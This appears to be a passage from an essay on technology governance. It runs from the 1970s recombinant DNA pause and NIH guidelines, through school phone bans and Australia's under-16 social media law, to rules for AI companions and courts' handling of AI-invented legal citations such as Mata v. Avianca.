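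In 1973, scientists at a conference on nucleic acids asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and Berg came to lead the academy's committee on them. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to hold off on two types of experiment:

- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it;
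- joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself in a bacterium.

They advised caution with experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask for a halt. They asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to consider setting up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

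Many scientists protested the pause, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. "Everyone" may be too strong, since the library belongs to NIH and a secret breach would have been hard to detect. Time's *Doomsday* found the nearest precedent in 1939, when a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use.

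### Why the pause held

The pause probably held because few people had to comply and they had to give up fairly little. Only a few groups could do this work in 1974. The signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped develop the method, so the people asking for a pause were giving up experiments of their own. (The heads of the leading AI laboratories did not sign the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI training.) Many of the American groups also depended on NIH for money, and anyone who ignored the letter would probably be questioned about it when they next applied for a grant.

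The list of experiments was specific enough that researchers could tell whether a project was on it, and it left out most of molecular biology. Scientists also knew they would meet within months to reconsider the pause, so waiting was easier than fighting it.

Nobody can test how the 1974 pause would have gone without one of these conditions, but a later pause fits the same pattern. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) recounts that in 2012, after two NIH-funded groups found that a more transmissible bird flu virus was possible, scientists began a planned 60-day pause on certain experiments. That pause also involved a narrow line of research, few laboratories and a shared funder, but it lasted about a year.

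### What the scientists agreed at Asilomar

In February 1975 about 150 scientists (*Time* counted 134) met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, to decide whether the pause should end. Some lawyers also took part. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, reported that the participants wanted most of the work to go ahead, with precautions to match the estimated risk of each experiment. They described four levels:

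| Estimated risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are measurable and probably very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Creates new kinds of organism, but probably not more harmful ones | No pipetting by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that makes a fine spray |
| Moderate | Could well create something that causes disease or ecological damage | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards |
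| High | Could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of all exhaust air and waste |

These precautions are forms of physical containment. The participants emphasized biological containment even more, which means using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory and DNA carriers that cannot spread to other hosts. At the two highest levels, they wanted both weakened bacteria and physical barriers.

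They still ruled out some experiments, including any that used toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They also ruled out growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make something harmful.

The scientists wanted protection to be strictest at first and to change as evidence came in, and they listed the evidence they lacked. Little was known about how well laboratory bacteria survived outside the lab, or whether the added DNA would make them hardier. Molecular biologists did not usually study such questions, so they would need help from people who did. Parliament had not listed what it needed to find out when it kept renewing the Red Flag Act.

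This partly avoided the Collingridge dilemma, because researchers could learn about the hazards from small, contained experiments while the technology was still easy to stop. The approach depended on the containment working, since an escaped organism that reproduces could be impossible to recall.

### The NIH guidelines

According to Singer's *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977), NIH announced its guidelines on 23 June 1976 and published them on 7 July. NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* describes them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations they replaced.

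Each type of permitted experiment required a level of physical containment, from P1 (an ordinary laboratory) to P4 (a sealed one), and a level of biological containment. A higher level of one could sometimes make up for a lower level of the other. Researchers working with random fragments of primate DNA needed a weakened bacterium and a P4 laboratory, or a P3 laboratory if further tests had confirmed the bacterium's weakness. The guidelines prohibited releasing altered organisms into the environment.

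The new rules also created roles. NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which came to include lay members as well as scientists, oversaw the guidelines nationally. Each institution needed its own committee to review projects, first called a biohazards committee and later an institutional biosafety committee. Institutions doing the more dangerous work later also had to appoint a biological safety officer to inspect laboratories and investigate accidents.

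An institution therefore chose the people who judged its own projects. This was a milder form of the problem Congress created in 1838, when it had boat owners pay their boiler inspectors. NIH later required some committee members to come from outside the institution. NIH's power came from its grants, so it could not bind a company that received none.

### Cambridge holds its own hearings

On the day NIH announced the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on the same research. Harvard was planning a special laboratory for it, and a local weekly had published an exposé. Mayor Alfred Vellucci told the university's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople (*Hypothetical Risk*, MIT, 1976).

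At a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Some people wanted the board to include both supporters and opponents of the research. The city manager, James Sullivan, wrote in a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976) that he had rejected this idea because it would set members against each other.

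The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. It decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. In February 1977, the council made nearly all of the board's recommendations law. Vellucci had fought for a ban, but The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that he voted for the ordinance.

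The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology* required every institution using the technology in the city, whoever funded the work, to write a safety manual, submit it to a new city committee and train everyone in the laboratory. In 1980 the council revived the review board, which had been dormant since 1977, to study commercial manufacture (McKibben (1980), in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*).

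The residents on the board reached a position on safety close to NIH's. They also gave the decision public backing that scientists at a private conference could not.

The ordinance may even have helped business. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) says that the biotechnology company Biogen chose Cambridge for its pilot plant because the rules were clear and enforceable. But Walter Gilbert, one of Biogen's founders, was a Harvard professor, so the company had other reasons to be there. It is safer to conclude only that local regulation did not drive the industry away.

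### Experiments first, then looser rules

In the late 1970s, researchers began to fill the gaps that the Asilomar participants had listed. Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe at NIH tested the fear about tumour viruses. Their team put DNA from polyoma, a virus that can cause tumours in mice, into weakened *E. coli* and gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. The bacteria did not infect the mice. Some forms of the recombinant DNA caused infections when the team injected them without the bacteria, but far less readily than the virus.

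In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what they knew about K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. They concluded that it was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen, partly because it colonised the gut so poorly. Within about four years of the Berg letter, American scientists had completed more than 250 studies using recombinant DNA, and the risks were still hypothetical.

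NIH first relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978. The Congressional Research Service (1982) lists the steps that followed:

- In early 1980 NIH eased the rules for K-12, which scientists used in about 80% of studies. Many of them now had to notify only their local committee.
- In November 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment requirements and changed the notification rules again.
- In July 1981 the advisory committee voted to exempt research with K-12 and a few other hosts, after representatives of the local committees wrote to ask for changes.

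The evidence was better for some of these decisions than for others, because the experiments produced much more information about K-12 than about other organisms. The people who wrote in 1981 also came from committees that universities and other research institutions had appointed, so they knew how the rules worked but had an interest in less paperwork.

The results also do not show that the pause prevented an accident. If the danger was as small as later experiments suggest, there was little to prevent, and scientists took precautions for several years that much of the work did not need. But they could not have known that in 1974, and the rules loosened within a few years.

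### Who was missing from the discussion

The molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained in 1975 that Asilomar had given "no explicit consideration" to the wider social and ethical implications, including the eventual engineering of human beings (quoted in Inf'OGM, 2025). The historian Charles Weiner similarly described the meeting as being about "the means, not the ends" (quoted in GMWatch, 2025). Inf'OGM and GMWatch both campaign against genetically modified crops, but the criticism describes the meeting fairly, because the organisers had defined the question as one of laboratory safety.

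They had a reasonable defence. Accidental infection was the urgent problem, and experiments could help settle it. Biologists had no special authority to decide whether anyone should alter human genes. But this defence works only if somebody else takes up that larger question, and a successful safety meeting can make it look settled.

Critics also objected that scientists were judging a technique their own careers depended on. The scientists could reply that they had called the pause themselves, that NIH imposed stricter rules than they had proposed, and that the Cambridge residents, who had no careers at stake, reached much the same conclusion. This doesn't excuse leaving the public out at the start, because if the Cambridge board had found a serious danger in late 1976, scientists would already have been doing most of the research for nearly two years.

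The gap in the guidelines for private companies was harder to defend. Two environmental organisations, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Environmental Defense Fund, petitioned the government for rules that would bind everyone, including corporations. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. Following the guidelines therefore remained voluntary for companies without federal funding, except in a few places such as Cambridge that had their own laws.

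### Mirror life, and a return to Asilomar

In February 2025, 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary (Los Angeles Review of Books, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*). They produced 27 "entreaties" on how to govern biotechnology (Rice University, *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*). Each needed the support of at least 30 participants, a tenth of those present (Rice Magazine, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*).

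The participants did broadly agree about mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and living things overwhelmingly use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might fail to stop it.

In December 2024 an international group of scientists called for a moratorium on creating mirror life until there is "compelling evidence for reassurance". The Congressional Research Service notes that some researchers thought it unwise to raise the alarm so long before anyone could build such an organism. The group estimated that building one within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) estimates that mirror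 life is 10 to 30 years away.

That distance makes a halt easier to accept, because scientists would be giving up an experiment that nobody can yet perform. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that no group is known to be trying to create a mirror organism, although the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million for work towards mirror cells as recently as 2019. The critic Biosafety Now, in *spineless again*, complains that the 2025 participants agreed about this distant threat but reached no consensus on AI, synthetic cells or research on dangerous pathogens, which scientists are already doing.

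Deciding where the halt should begin is harder. Chemists make mirror versions of single molecules because they may become longer-lasting drugs, and the United Nations University's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology* rates the risks of those molecules as low. But Ireland quotes the same UN advisers warning in March 2026 that laboratories had already built several of the parts of a mirror cell, including enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material. Other biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch, and their success would help anyone who wanted to build a mirror cell. The 1974 list named experiments that researchers could leave out, whereas useful research shares many of its early steps with the dangerous project of making mirror life.

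The US government has since barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. A footnote to its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, includes this work in a ban on funding research that makes biological agents more dangerous. According to another footnote, though, stopping such work at every American organisation would require new legislation.

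### Replacing the 1976 guidelines

NIH is now rewriting the guidelines. Since June 2025, institutional biosafety committees have had to post their meeting minutes online, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposed a replacement for the guidelines that would cover natural pathogens, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that cause brain disease) as well as genetically modified organisms. A single committee member could approve some low-risk projects. Research on new kinds of organism with no established containment level would need approval from both NIH and the local committee.

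Every committee would need at least two members from outside the institution and would have to publish its accident reports. Institutions could report near-misses confidentially to an independent data centre, and NIH could not use those reports to punish them unless something had escaped or somebody had been infected. That should produce less biased figures than the car industry's accident service did in the 1920s, because the organisation analysing the reports would have less stake in who gets the blame.

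NIH took comments until 19 October 2026 and planned to publish the final policy that autumn, to take effect six months later. The policy would cover all relevant research at any institution that receives NIH money, including projects funded by others. NIH would only encourage other organisations to follow it, so private companies with no NIH funding would remain outside the rules, as in 1976.

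## Phones and social media: restrictions added after mass adoption

Schools and governments mostly restricted phones and social media after these had become central to teenagers' daily lives, whereas biologists restricted genetic engineering when only a few laboratories could do it. Figlio and Özek (2025), in *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes*, cite a survey in which 88% of Americans aged 13 to 18 owned a smartphone in 2021. In 2023, Florida became the first US state with a statewide school phone ban. These restrictions came at the late stage of the Collingridge dilemma, when a technology has become hard to change, though researchers still disagree about how much harm phones and social media do.

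### Manners that formed without a plan

The norm against answering a phone at the dinner table didn't need a law, because other diners can show their annoyance immediately and the offender soon learns what they expect. Telephone companies couldn't rely on this kind of immediate disapproval when they tried to stop gossip. Quiet railway carriages began in a similar way to the dinner table norm. Around 2000, regular commuters on an early Amtrak train from Philadelphia to Washington asked the conductor for a car without phone calls. Amtrak later extended the idea to other trains, giving its staff a rule to enforce.

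Social media is harder for individuals to limit on their own, because a teenager who gives it up alone can lose touch with friends who don't. Many teenagers might want everyone to use it less but not want to go first. That is one argument for a restriction that covers a whole school or country at once.

### What happened when schools banned phones

More than half of the world's countries and about two-thirds of US states have passed laws limiting phones in schools, according to *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026). Most of the good evidence on whether these limits work is very recent.

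The SMART Schools study (Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues, 2025, *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing*) compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 20 English schools that prohibited recreational phone use during the day and 10 that allowed it. On a wellbeing scale from 14 to 70, pupils at the restrictive schools scored 0.48 points lower after adjustment for other differences, a gap that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 2.05 points lower to 1.06 points higher). A benefit of 3 points, the smallest the researchers considered important, therefore looks unlikely.

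Pupils at the restrictive schools spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during school hours, but their total weekday use was no lower. They may have used their phones more at home.

The two groups of schools were more alike than they sound. Nine of the ten permissive schools allowed phones only at certain times or in certain places, and 16 of the 20 restrictive ones let pupils keep switched-off phones in their bags. The study also had no measurements from before the schools chose their policies, so it couldn't show whether schools with worse problems had adopted stricter rules.

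Goodyear and colleagues did find that pupils who spent more time on their phones had worse wellbeing, slept less and behaved worse in class. Weiss and Bonell (2025), in *Smartphone use and mental health*, object that most such evidence shows only a correlation. Phone use may make teenagers unhappy, but it may also result from their unhappiness.

Studies that follow schools over time offer a better test. Figlio and Özek examined one of the ten largest school districts in the United States, which went beyond Florida's law by making students put their phones away all day. They compared schools where students had used phones heavily before the ban with schools where students had used them less, because every school in the district had to comply. They estimated earlier use by comparing phone location data from normal school days with data from days when only teachers came in.

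Suspensions rose by 12% in the first year, and in-school suspensions of Black students rose by about 30%. By spring of the second year, test scores had risen by 1.1 percentiles and the increase in suspensions had mostly disappeared. Students also had fewer unexcused absences, which could account for nearly half of the test-score gain in middle and high schools.

Allcott and colleagues studied a stricter measure nationwide. Students carry their phones in magnetically locked fabric pouches that they can't open until the end of the day. Yondr, the main manufacturer, supplied records on 4,607 public schools that had bought pouches, and the researchers compared schools that adopted them with similar schools that hadn't. They published their analysis plan in advance, which reduces the worry that they or the company could pick a flattering result.

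The pouches reduced phone use. Teachers' estimates of the share of students using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13%, and phone location signals from the schools fell by about 30% by the third year. Suspensions rose by about 16% in the first year and then fell back. Students' wellbeing dropped at first but was higher than expected by the second year after adoption. Only the earlier adopters had used pouches for that long, so the improvement may partly reflect differences between those schools and the others. Test scores, attendance and online bullying hardly changed.

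Rio de Janeiro's city schools banned phones from lessons in August 2023 and from the whole school day in February 2024. *The Educational Impacts of School Phone Bans* (Lichand, Moreno-Louzada and colleagues, 2026) used test results from nearly 197,000 students at 325 middle schools. It found that scores improved more at schools that hadn't already had strict phone rules, where the ban was a bigger change, than at schools that had.

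They also suggest that the ban's total effect may have been two or three times as large as this difference, because phone use fell in both groups. The share of principals who said that most or all students were on their phones in class fell from 52% to 19% in the less strict schools and from 40% to 15% in the strict ones, so the declines differed by only eight percentage points. The estimate of the total effect is shaky because it relies on principals remembering, in 2025, how many students had used phones before the ban.

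The only large randomised trial of a ban among these studies took place in colleges. Alp Sungu and colleagues assigned groups of students, nearly 17,000 in all, at ten Indian institutions either to leave their phones in a box during lectures or to carry on as usual, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can classroom cell phone bans boost grades*. Grades rose slightly under the ban, with about twice the gain among the weakest students and little among science and engineering students. Students who had experienced the ban became more supportive of it but also worried more about missing out. An earlier version of the paper reported a somewhat larger gain of 0.086 standard deviations, according to UMPI's *Removing Phones from Classrooms Improves Academic Performance*.

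### Why the studies disagree

Education researchers usually report gains in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Effect on test scores or grades |
|---|---|---|
| Goodyear and colleagues, England | Restrictive and permissive schools at one time | No clear difference |
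| Figlio and Özek, Florida | Schools with heavier and lighter phone use before a ban | +1.1 percentiles in the second year, or about 0.03 SD |
| Allcott and colleagues, United States | Schools with pouches and similar schools without | Close to zero overall, +0.024 SD in high schools |
| Lichand and colleagues, Rio de Janeiro | Schools with looser and stricter rules before a ban | +0.06 SD |
| Knowledge at Wharton, India | Randomly assigned groups of college students | +0.07 SD |

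None of these studies compares a complete ban with no rules. Most American schools that bought pouches already had some restriction, such as telling students to keep phones out of sight, so the pouch study mainly measures the effect of adding locked pouches to existing rules. In Florida and Rio, the comparison schools were under the same ban, which probably makes the estimates of its effect too low.

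Allcott and colleagues point out that students without phones may talk to each other or watch videos on a laptop instead, and that younger students may be more likely to become disruptive. Scores in middle schools fell very slightly after schools introduced the pouches. Florida's law also required districts to block social media on the school internet connection, which removed one alternative to phones. This might explain why the Florida district did a little better, although nobody has tested it.

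More time alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce gains. The Florida gains appeared in the second year, but the average effect in the pouch study was still near zero after three. How teachers use class time may matter more. LSE's *We shouldn't ban smartphones in the classroom for older teens* (2025) reports on experiments at a Chinese vocational school. Students there learned most when teachers built phones into the lesson, which a ban would have prevented.

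School staff are more enthusiastic about phone bans than the test results justify. In a survey of nearly 600 American educators, EdWeek (2026) found that about two-thirds saw benefits for learning, behaviour and wellbeing. Staff can see that the phones are gone, and calmer lessons are pleasant to teach, but students don't necessarily learn more in them. The evidence so far supports bans as a way to reduce phone use at school, but they look weak as a way to raise test scores. Any improvement in wellbeing may come only after a difficult first year.

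### Australia's age limit

Australia went further and restricted social media itself. Since 10 December 2025, platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to prevent Australians under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, listed ten platforms it thought the law covered: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. It told them to find and remove underage accounts, stop children from opening new ones, and offer a fair way to appeal. Asking users to type in their age would not be enough.

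Social Media Today reports that platforms had removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts after three months. Daily Excelsior's *Social media giants are not complying with under-16s social media ban* points out that one child can have several accounts, so the figure does not necessarily mean the ban was a near-total success.

A survey gives a better idea of what changed. For eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), researchers questioned 803 children aged 10 to 15, and their parents, shortly before or around the start of the law and again in March and April 2026:

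| Measure | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who agreed that those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
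| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Across the ten platforms, the survey's figures add up to about 1.4 accounts in use per child before the law and 1.1 afterwards. Australia has roughly two million children of these ages, so that would be a fall of about half a million accounts. The survey counted at most one account per child on each platform, but the gap between its figure and the official total of 4.7 million suggests that many of the accounts in that total were duplicates or unused.

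Most children who kept an account could do so easily. Half of them (50.2%) said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Stanford Social Media Lab's *Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In* calls this the most important figure in the report. Another 18.2% said the platform had wrongly estimated their age, and 37.1% had listed themselves as 16 or over. Few used a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country.

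A separate study in the *British Medical Journal* followed 408 Australians aged 12 to 17. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms. Between 15% and 19% had used a fake account, and between 9% and 29% had used someone else's. Daily use stayed the same among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16, who could keep their accounts and so provide a rough comparison. If use among 14- and 15-year-olds would also have risen without the law, the law reduced it by slightly more than the small fall suggests.

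In the eSafety survey, the share of children using restricted platforms fell by only four percentage points, but the share who thought that most of their peers used social media fell by eleven. On Bicchieri's account, a norm depends on such beliefs about what others do, so the law may have begun to weaken the pressure to join in. But the effect could disappear as children discover that their friends are still online.

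Some children moved to other services. The share using Pinterest, which eSafety had not listed, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and use of Reddit rose even though it was listed. Children also used messaging services and online games more often. Holt (2026) reports in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* that use of AI chatbots, another possible substitute, showed no statistically significant change.

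Parents' lower awareness may be a more serious problem, because a child who believes that having an account is against the rules has a reason to hide it and may be slower to ask for help when something goes wrong. Children's wellbeing and offline activities hardly changed, and 65.4% of children said the restrictions had not affected them.

These results can't settle whether the law works. The survey has no comparison group of children in a country without the law, and it compares answers from late spring with answers from autumn, when children may use their phones differently anyway. eSafety argues that the platforms haven't yet created the conditions for the law to work. That may be true, but eSafety enforces the law and so has an interest in blaming incomplete compliance for a disappointing result, though academics from outside the agency did review the report.

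Australia has at least planned to find out. The researchers will question families again for two years, and the law requires an independent review.

### Enforcement, privacy and the countries that followed

In *Social media minimum age*, a compliance update from March 2026, the regulator eSafety acknowledged large-scale account removals but found "major gaps" and concluded that platforms were doing too little. In June the government proposed doubling the maximum fine to A$99 million and letting the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails, according to *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Senate committee backed the bill in August, according to *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority* (So, 2026).

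By October the government was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, according to Bloomberg, as cited by Hutchinson (2026) in *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations*. The law is also being challenged in Australia's highest court. McGuirk (2026), in *Australia’s highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, reported on the hearing in early November.

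Stricter enforcement would reduce privacy further, because the main failure so far is that platforms haven't asked users to verify their age, and fixing that means checking many more people. To identify users under 16, a platform must also check older users, which may involve analysing a photograph of their face or asking for a document. The Australian law limits the intrusion by barring platforms from making government identification the only option and requiring them to destroy the information afterwards, but users still have to trust companies to comply.

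Without waiting for the evaluation, Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye had all moved towards similar laws by June 2026, according to Xinhua. If those laws take effect at different times, researchers could compare children in countries with and without a limit, which the Australian survey can't do.

### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

A company can also add friction to its product without finding out who its users are. In 2018, after false rumours on WhatsApp had contributed to mob killings in India, the messaging service limited users to forwarding a message to five chats at once in India and 20 elsewhere. It applied the limit of five worldwide in January 2019. In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, it began letting users forward a message to only one chat at a time if the message had already passed through a chain of five or more forwards.

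A low forwarding limit can greatly reduce a message's reach because each round of forwarding can multiply the number of recipients. Suppose each chat contains one new person, who forwards the message to as many chats as the limit allows. The fifth round reaches 3.2 million people with a limit of 20 (20 × 20 × 20 × 20 × 20), 3,125 people with a limit of five, and one person with a limit of one.

Real messages don't spread so neatly, because one chat can be a group with hundreds of members, and a determined user can forward a message repeatedly or copy the text into a new one. The forwarding limits mainly stop people from spreading something widely without thinking.

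WhatsApp announced later in April 2020 that the number of heavily forwarded messages had fallen by 70%. This is a much bigger change than Australia's age limit has produced so far, but the figure comes from the company and nobody outside could check it. It also covers messages of every kind. WhatsApp can't read encrypted messages, so it limits them by how often they have been forwarded, which slows a useful health notice as much as a dangerous rumour. The fall in forwarding doesn't show how many people stopped believing false things, or whether the rumours moved to another service.

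The design avoided several of the problems with age limits. Every user got the new limit through a software update, nobody had to prove their age, and WhatsApp could have removed the limit just as easily. As with the switch to dial telephones, the change didn't depend on users' agreement. But a forwarding limit addresses harm that comes from messages reaching many people, so it would do nothing for a teenager who spends all evening talking to one chatbot.

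### The same tools for AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use as a friend, partner or confidant. Lawmakers have begun to restrict AI companions sooner than they restricted social media, but with similar tools.

New York's law took effect in November 2025. Companies must tell users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours if it continues, that they aren't talking to a person. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's law, SB 243, followed in January 2026. When a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind the user every three hours to take a break. Companies must also take measures to prevent companions from producing sexually explicit images for minors, and people harmed by a violation can sue.

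Companies added some of the friction themselves. OpenAI introduced break reminders in ChatGPT in August 2025. That November, Character.AI, one of the best-known companion services, barred users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters after families sued it over harm to their children. Australia instead regulates companion services through industry codes, which since March 2026 have required them to keep sexual and self-harm material away from children.

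Age limits for AI companions will run into the difficulties Australia has had with social media. California's break reminders depend on the company knowing that a user is a minor, so a company can easily avoid them by never asking. Asking everyone's age would bring back the privacy problem, which may be worse here because people tell companions things they wouldn't post in public. A teenager who can't use a companion app can also ask a general-purpose chatbot to play the same role.

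The evidence of harm has the same weakness as the evidence on phones, because lonely people may be more likely to seek out an AI companion. Individual cases can still justify a rule about suicidal users, since a company can direct someone in danger to a crisis line without knowing the average effect of its product.

Break reminders are easier to discount as a protection, partly because children can ignore them. Under the three-hour rule, a child who talks to a companion for two hours every night will never see one. Companies could test whether reminders help by randomly varying how often they appear, then measuring how long people keep talking and how they feel some weeks later. California's law doesn't require such tests. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but not whether anybody took a break.

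## Generative AI in the courts: a profession writes new rules

Lawmakers had to write new rules for AI companions, but the courts' existing rule against misleading a judge already covered legal documents written with AI. Lawyers who break this rule can lose their licences, as steamboat engineers could for negligence after 1852. ChatGPT brought generative AI, which produces text and images on request, to a mass audience in November 2022. Less than seven months later, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers who had relied on it. Judges and lawyers have argued since then about whether the existing rule is enough.

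### *Mata v. Avianca*

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, the plaintiff's lawyers needed precedents to stop the judge from dismissing the case. Their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, they cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the decisions, the plaintiff's lawyers submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

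In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel punished the two lawyers and their firm, mainly for standing by their initial mistake. He ordered them to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

*Mata* made the problem famous, but it wasn't the first case. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) points to a ruling eight days earlier against a person who had no lawyer, and Charlotin's earliest entry is a Brazilian decision from April 2023.

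### Why models invent cases and courts find them

A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. Legal citations follow a strict pattern (the parties' names, a court, a year and a reference number), so a model can produce a convincing citation to a case that doesn't exist. Lawyers call these inventions hallucinations. *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025), the leading English judgment on the subject, includes an example. A barrister had cited a housing case called *El Gendi v Camden*, which does not exist. The reference number given for it belongs to a dispute over a charity's business rates.

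Courts are unusually good at catching false citations. A citation identifies one document, which anyone with access to a legal database can look up. The opposing lawyer is paid to find mistakes, and a judge who confirms one often describes it in a public order.

Scientific publishing has weaker checks than the courts. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that 146,932 of the citations from 2025 were invented. Journals and preprint moderators caught only a fraction of them. Nobody has audited court filings in the same way, so the court figures count only the invented citations that somebody noticed.

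### What the database counts

Charlotin started the database in April 2025, after looking for data on hallucinations and finding little. It grew quickly:

| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 149 |
| December 2025 | 712 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| November 2026 | 2,334 |

The June figure comes from eDiscovery Today, the December figure from Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, and the latest from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

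The database normally includes a case only if a court's decision found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, although Charlotin makes some exceptions. The database leaves out errors that nobody caught and those that a judge dealt with informally. It also covers the United States best, because American court records are easier to get. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (June 2026) reported that 1,116 of about 1,600 cases were American.

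Most of the people responsible are not lawyers. Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed the database for Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, found that people representing themselves accounted for most of the American cases. She links this to the cost of legal help, which leaves many people dependent on free or cheap AI tools (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The pattern in Britain is similar. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate British collection, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally classes 64% of them as involving people or companies without a lawyer, 18% as involving lawyers, and the rest as mixed or unclear. Some entries are only suspected cases, so the percentages are rough.

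The profession can discipline its own members, but not people who represent themselves. A judge can fine them or dismiss their claims, but they have no licence to lose and may never have heard of the duty to check.

### From a brief to a suspension

A recent case from Ohio shows how the existing rules work, and how long they can take. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) gives the sequence:

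1. In 2024 Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, sued the city on behalf of a security company. The case moved to federal court.
2. In April 2025 the city asked the court to dismiss it, and Wilson filed a brief in reply. About two weeks later the city reported that four of her cases did not exist and that some of her quotations were not in the opinions she cited.
3. The court gave Wilson until September to produce the four cases or explain why she couldn't. She sent 1,395 pages of case law, which did not include them.
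4. At a hearing she first offered three other cases. When the judge asked whether she had used AI, she said that she had.
5. In October 2025 the court ordered her to pay $7,500 and to send its order to her client and the local bar association.
6. On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely.

The city's lawyers found the problem in two weeks, but Wilson wasn't suspended for another year and a half. The suspension was partly for the invented cases, but she had also neglected other clients, one of whom won a $625,000 malpractice judgment, and by March 2026 she had paid nothing towards the $7,500.

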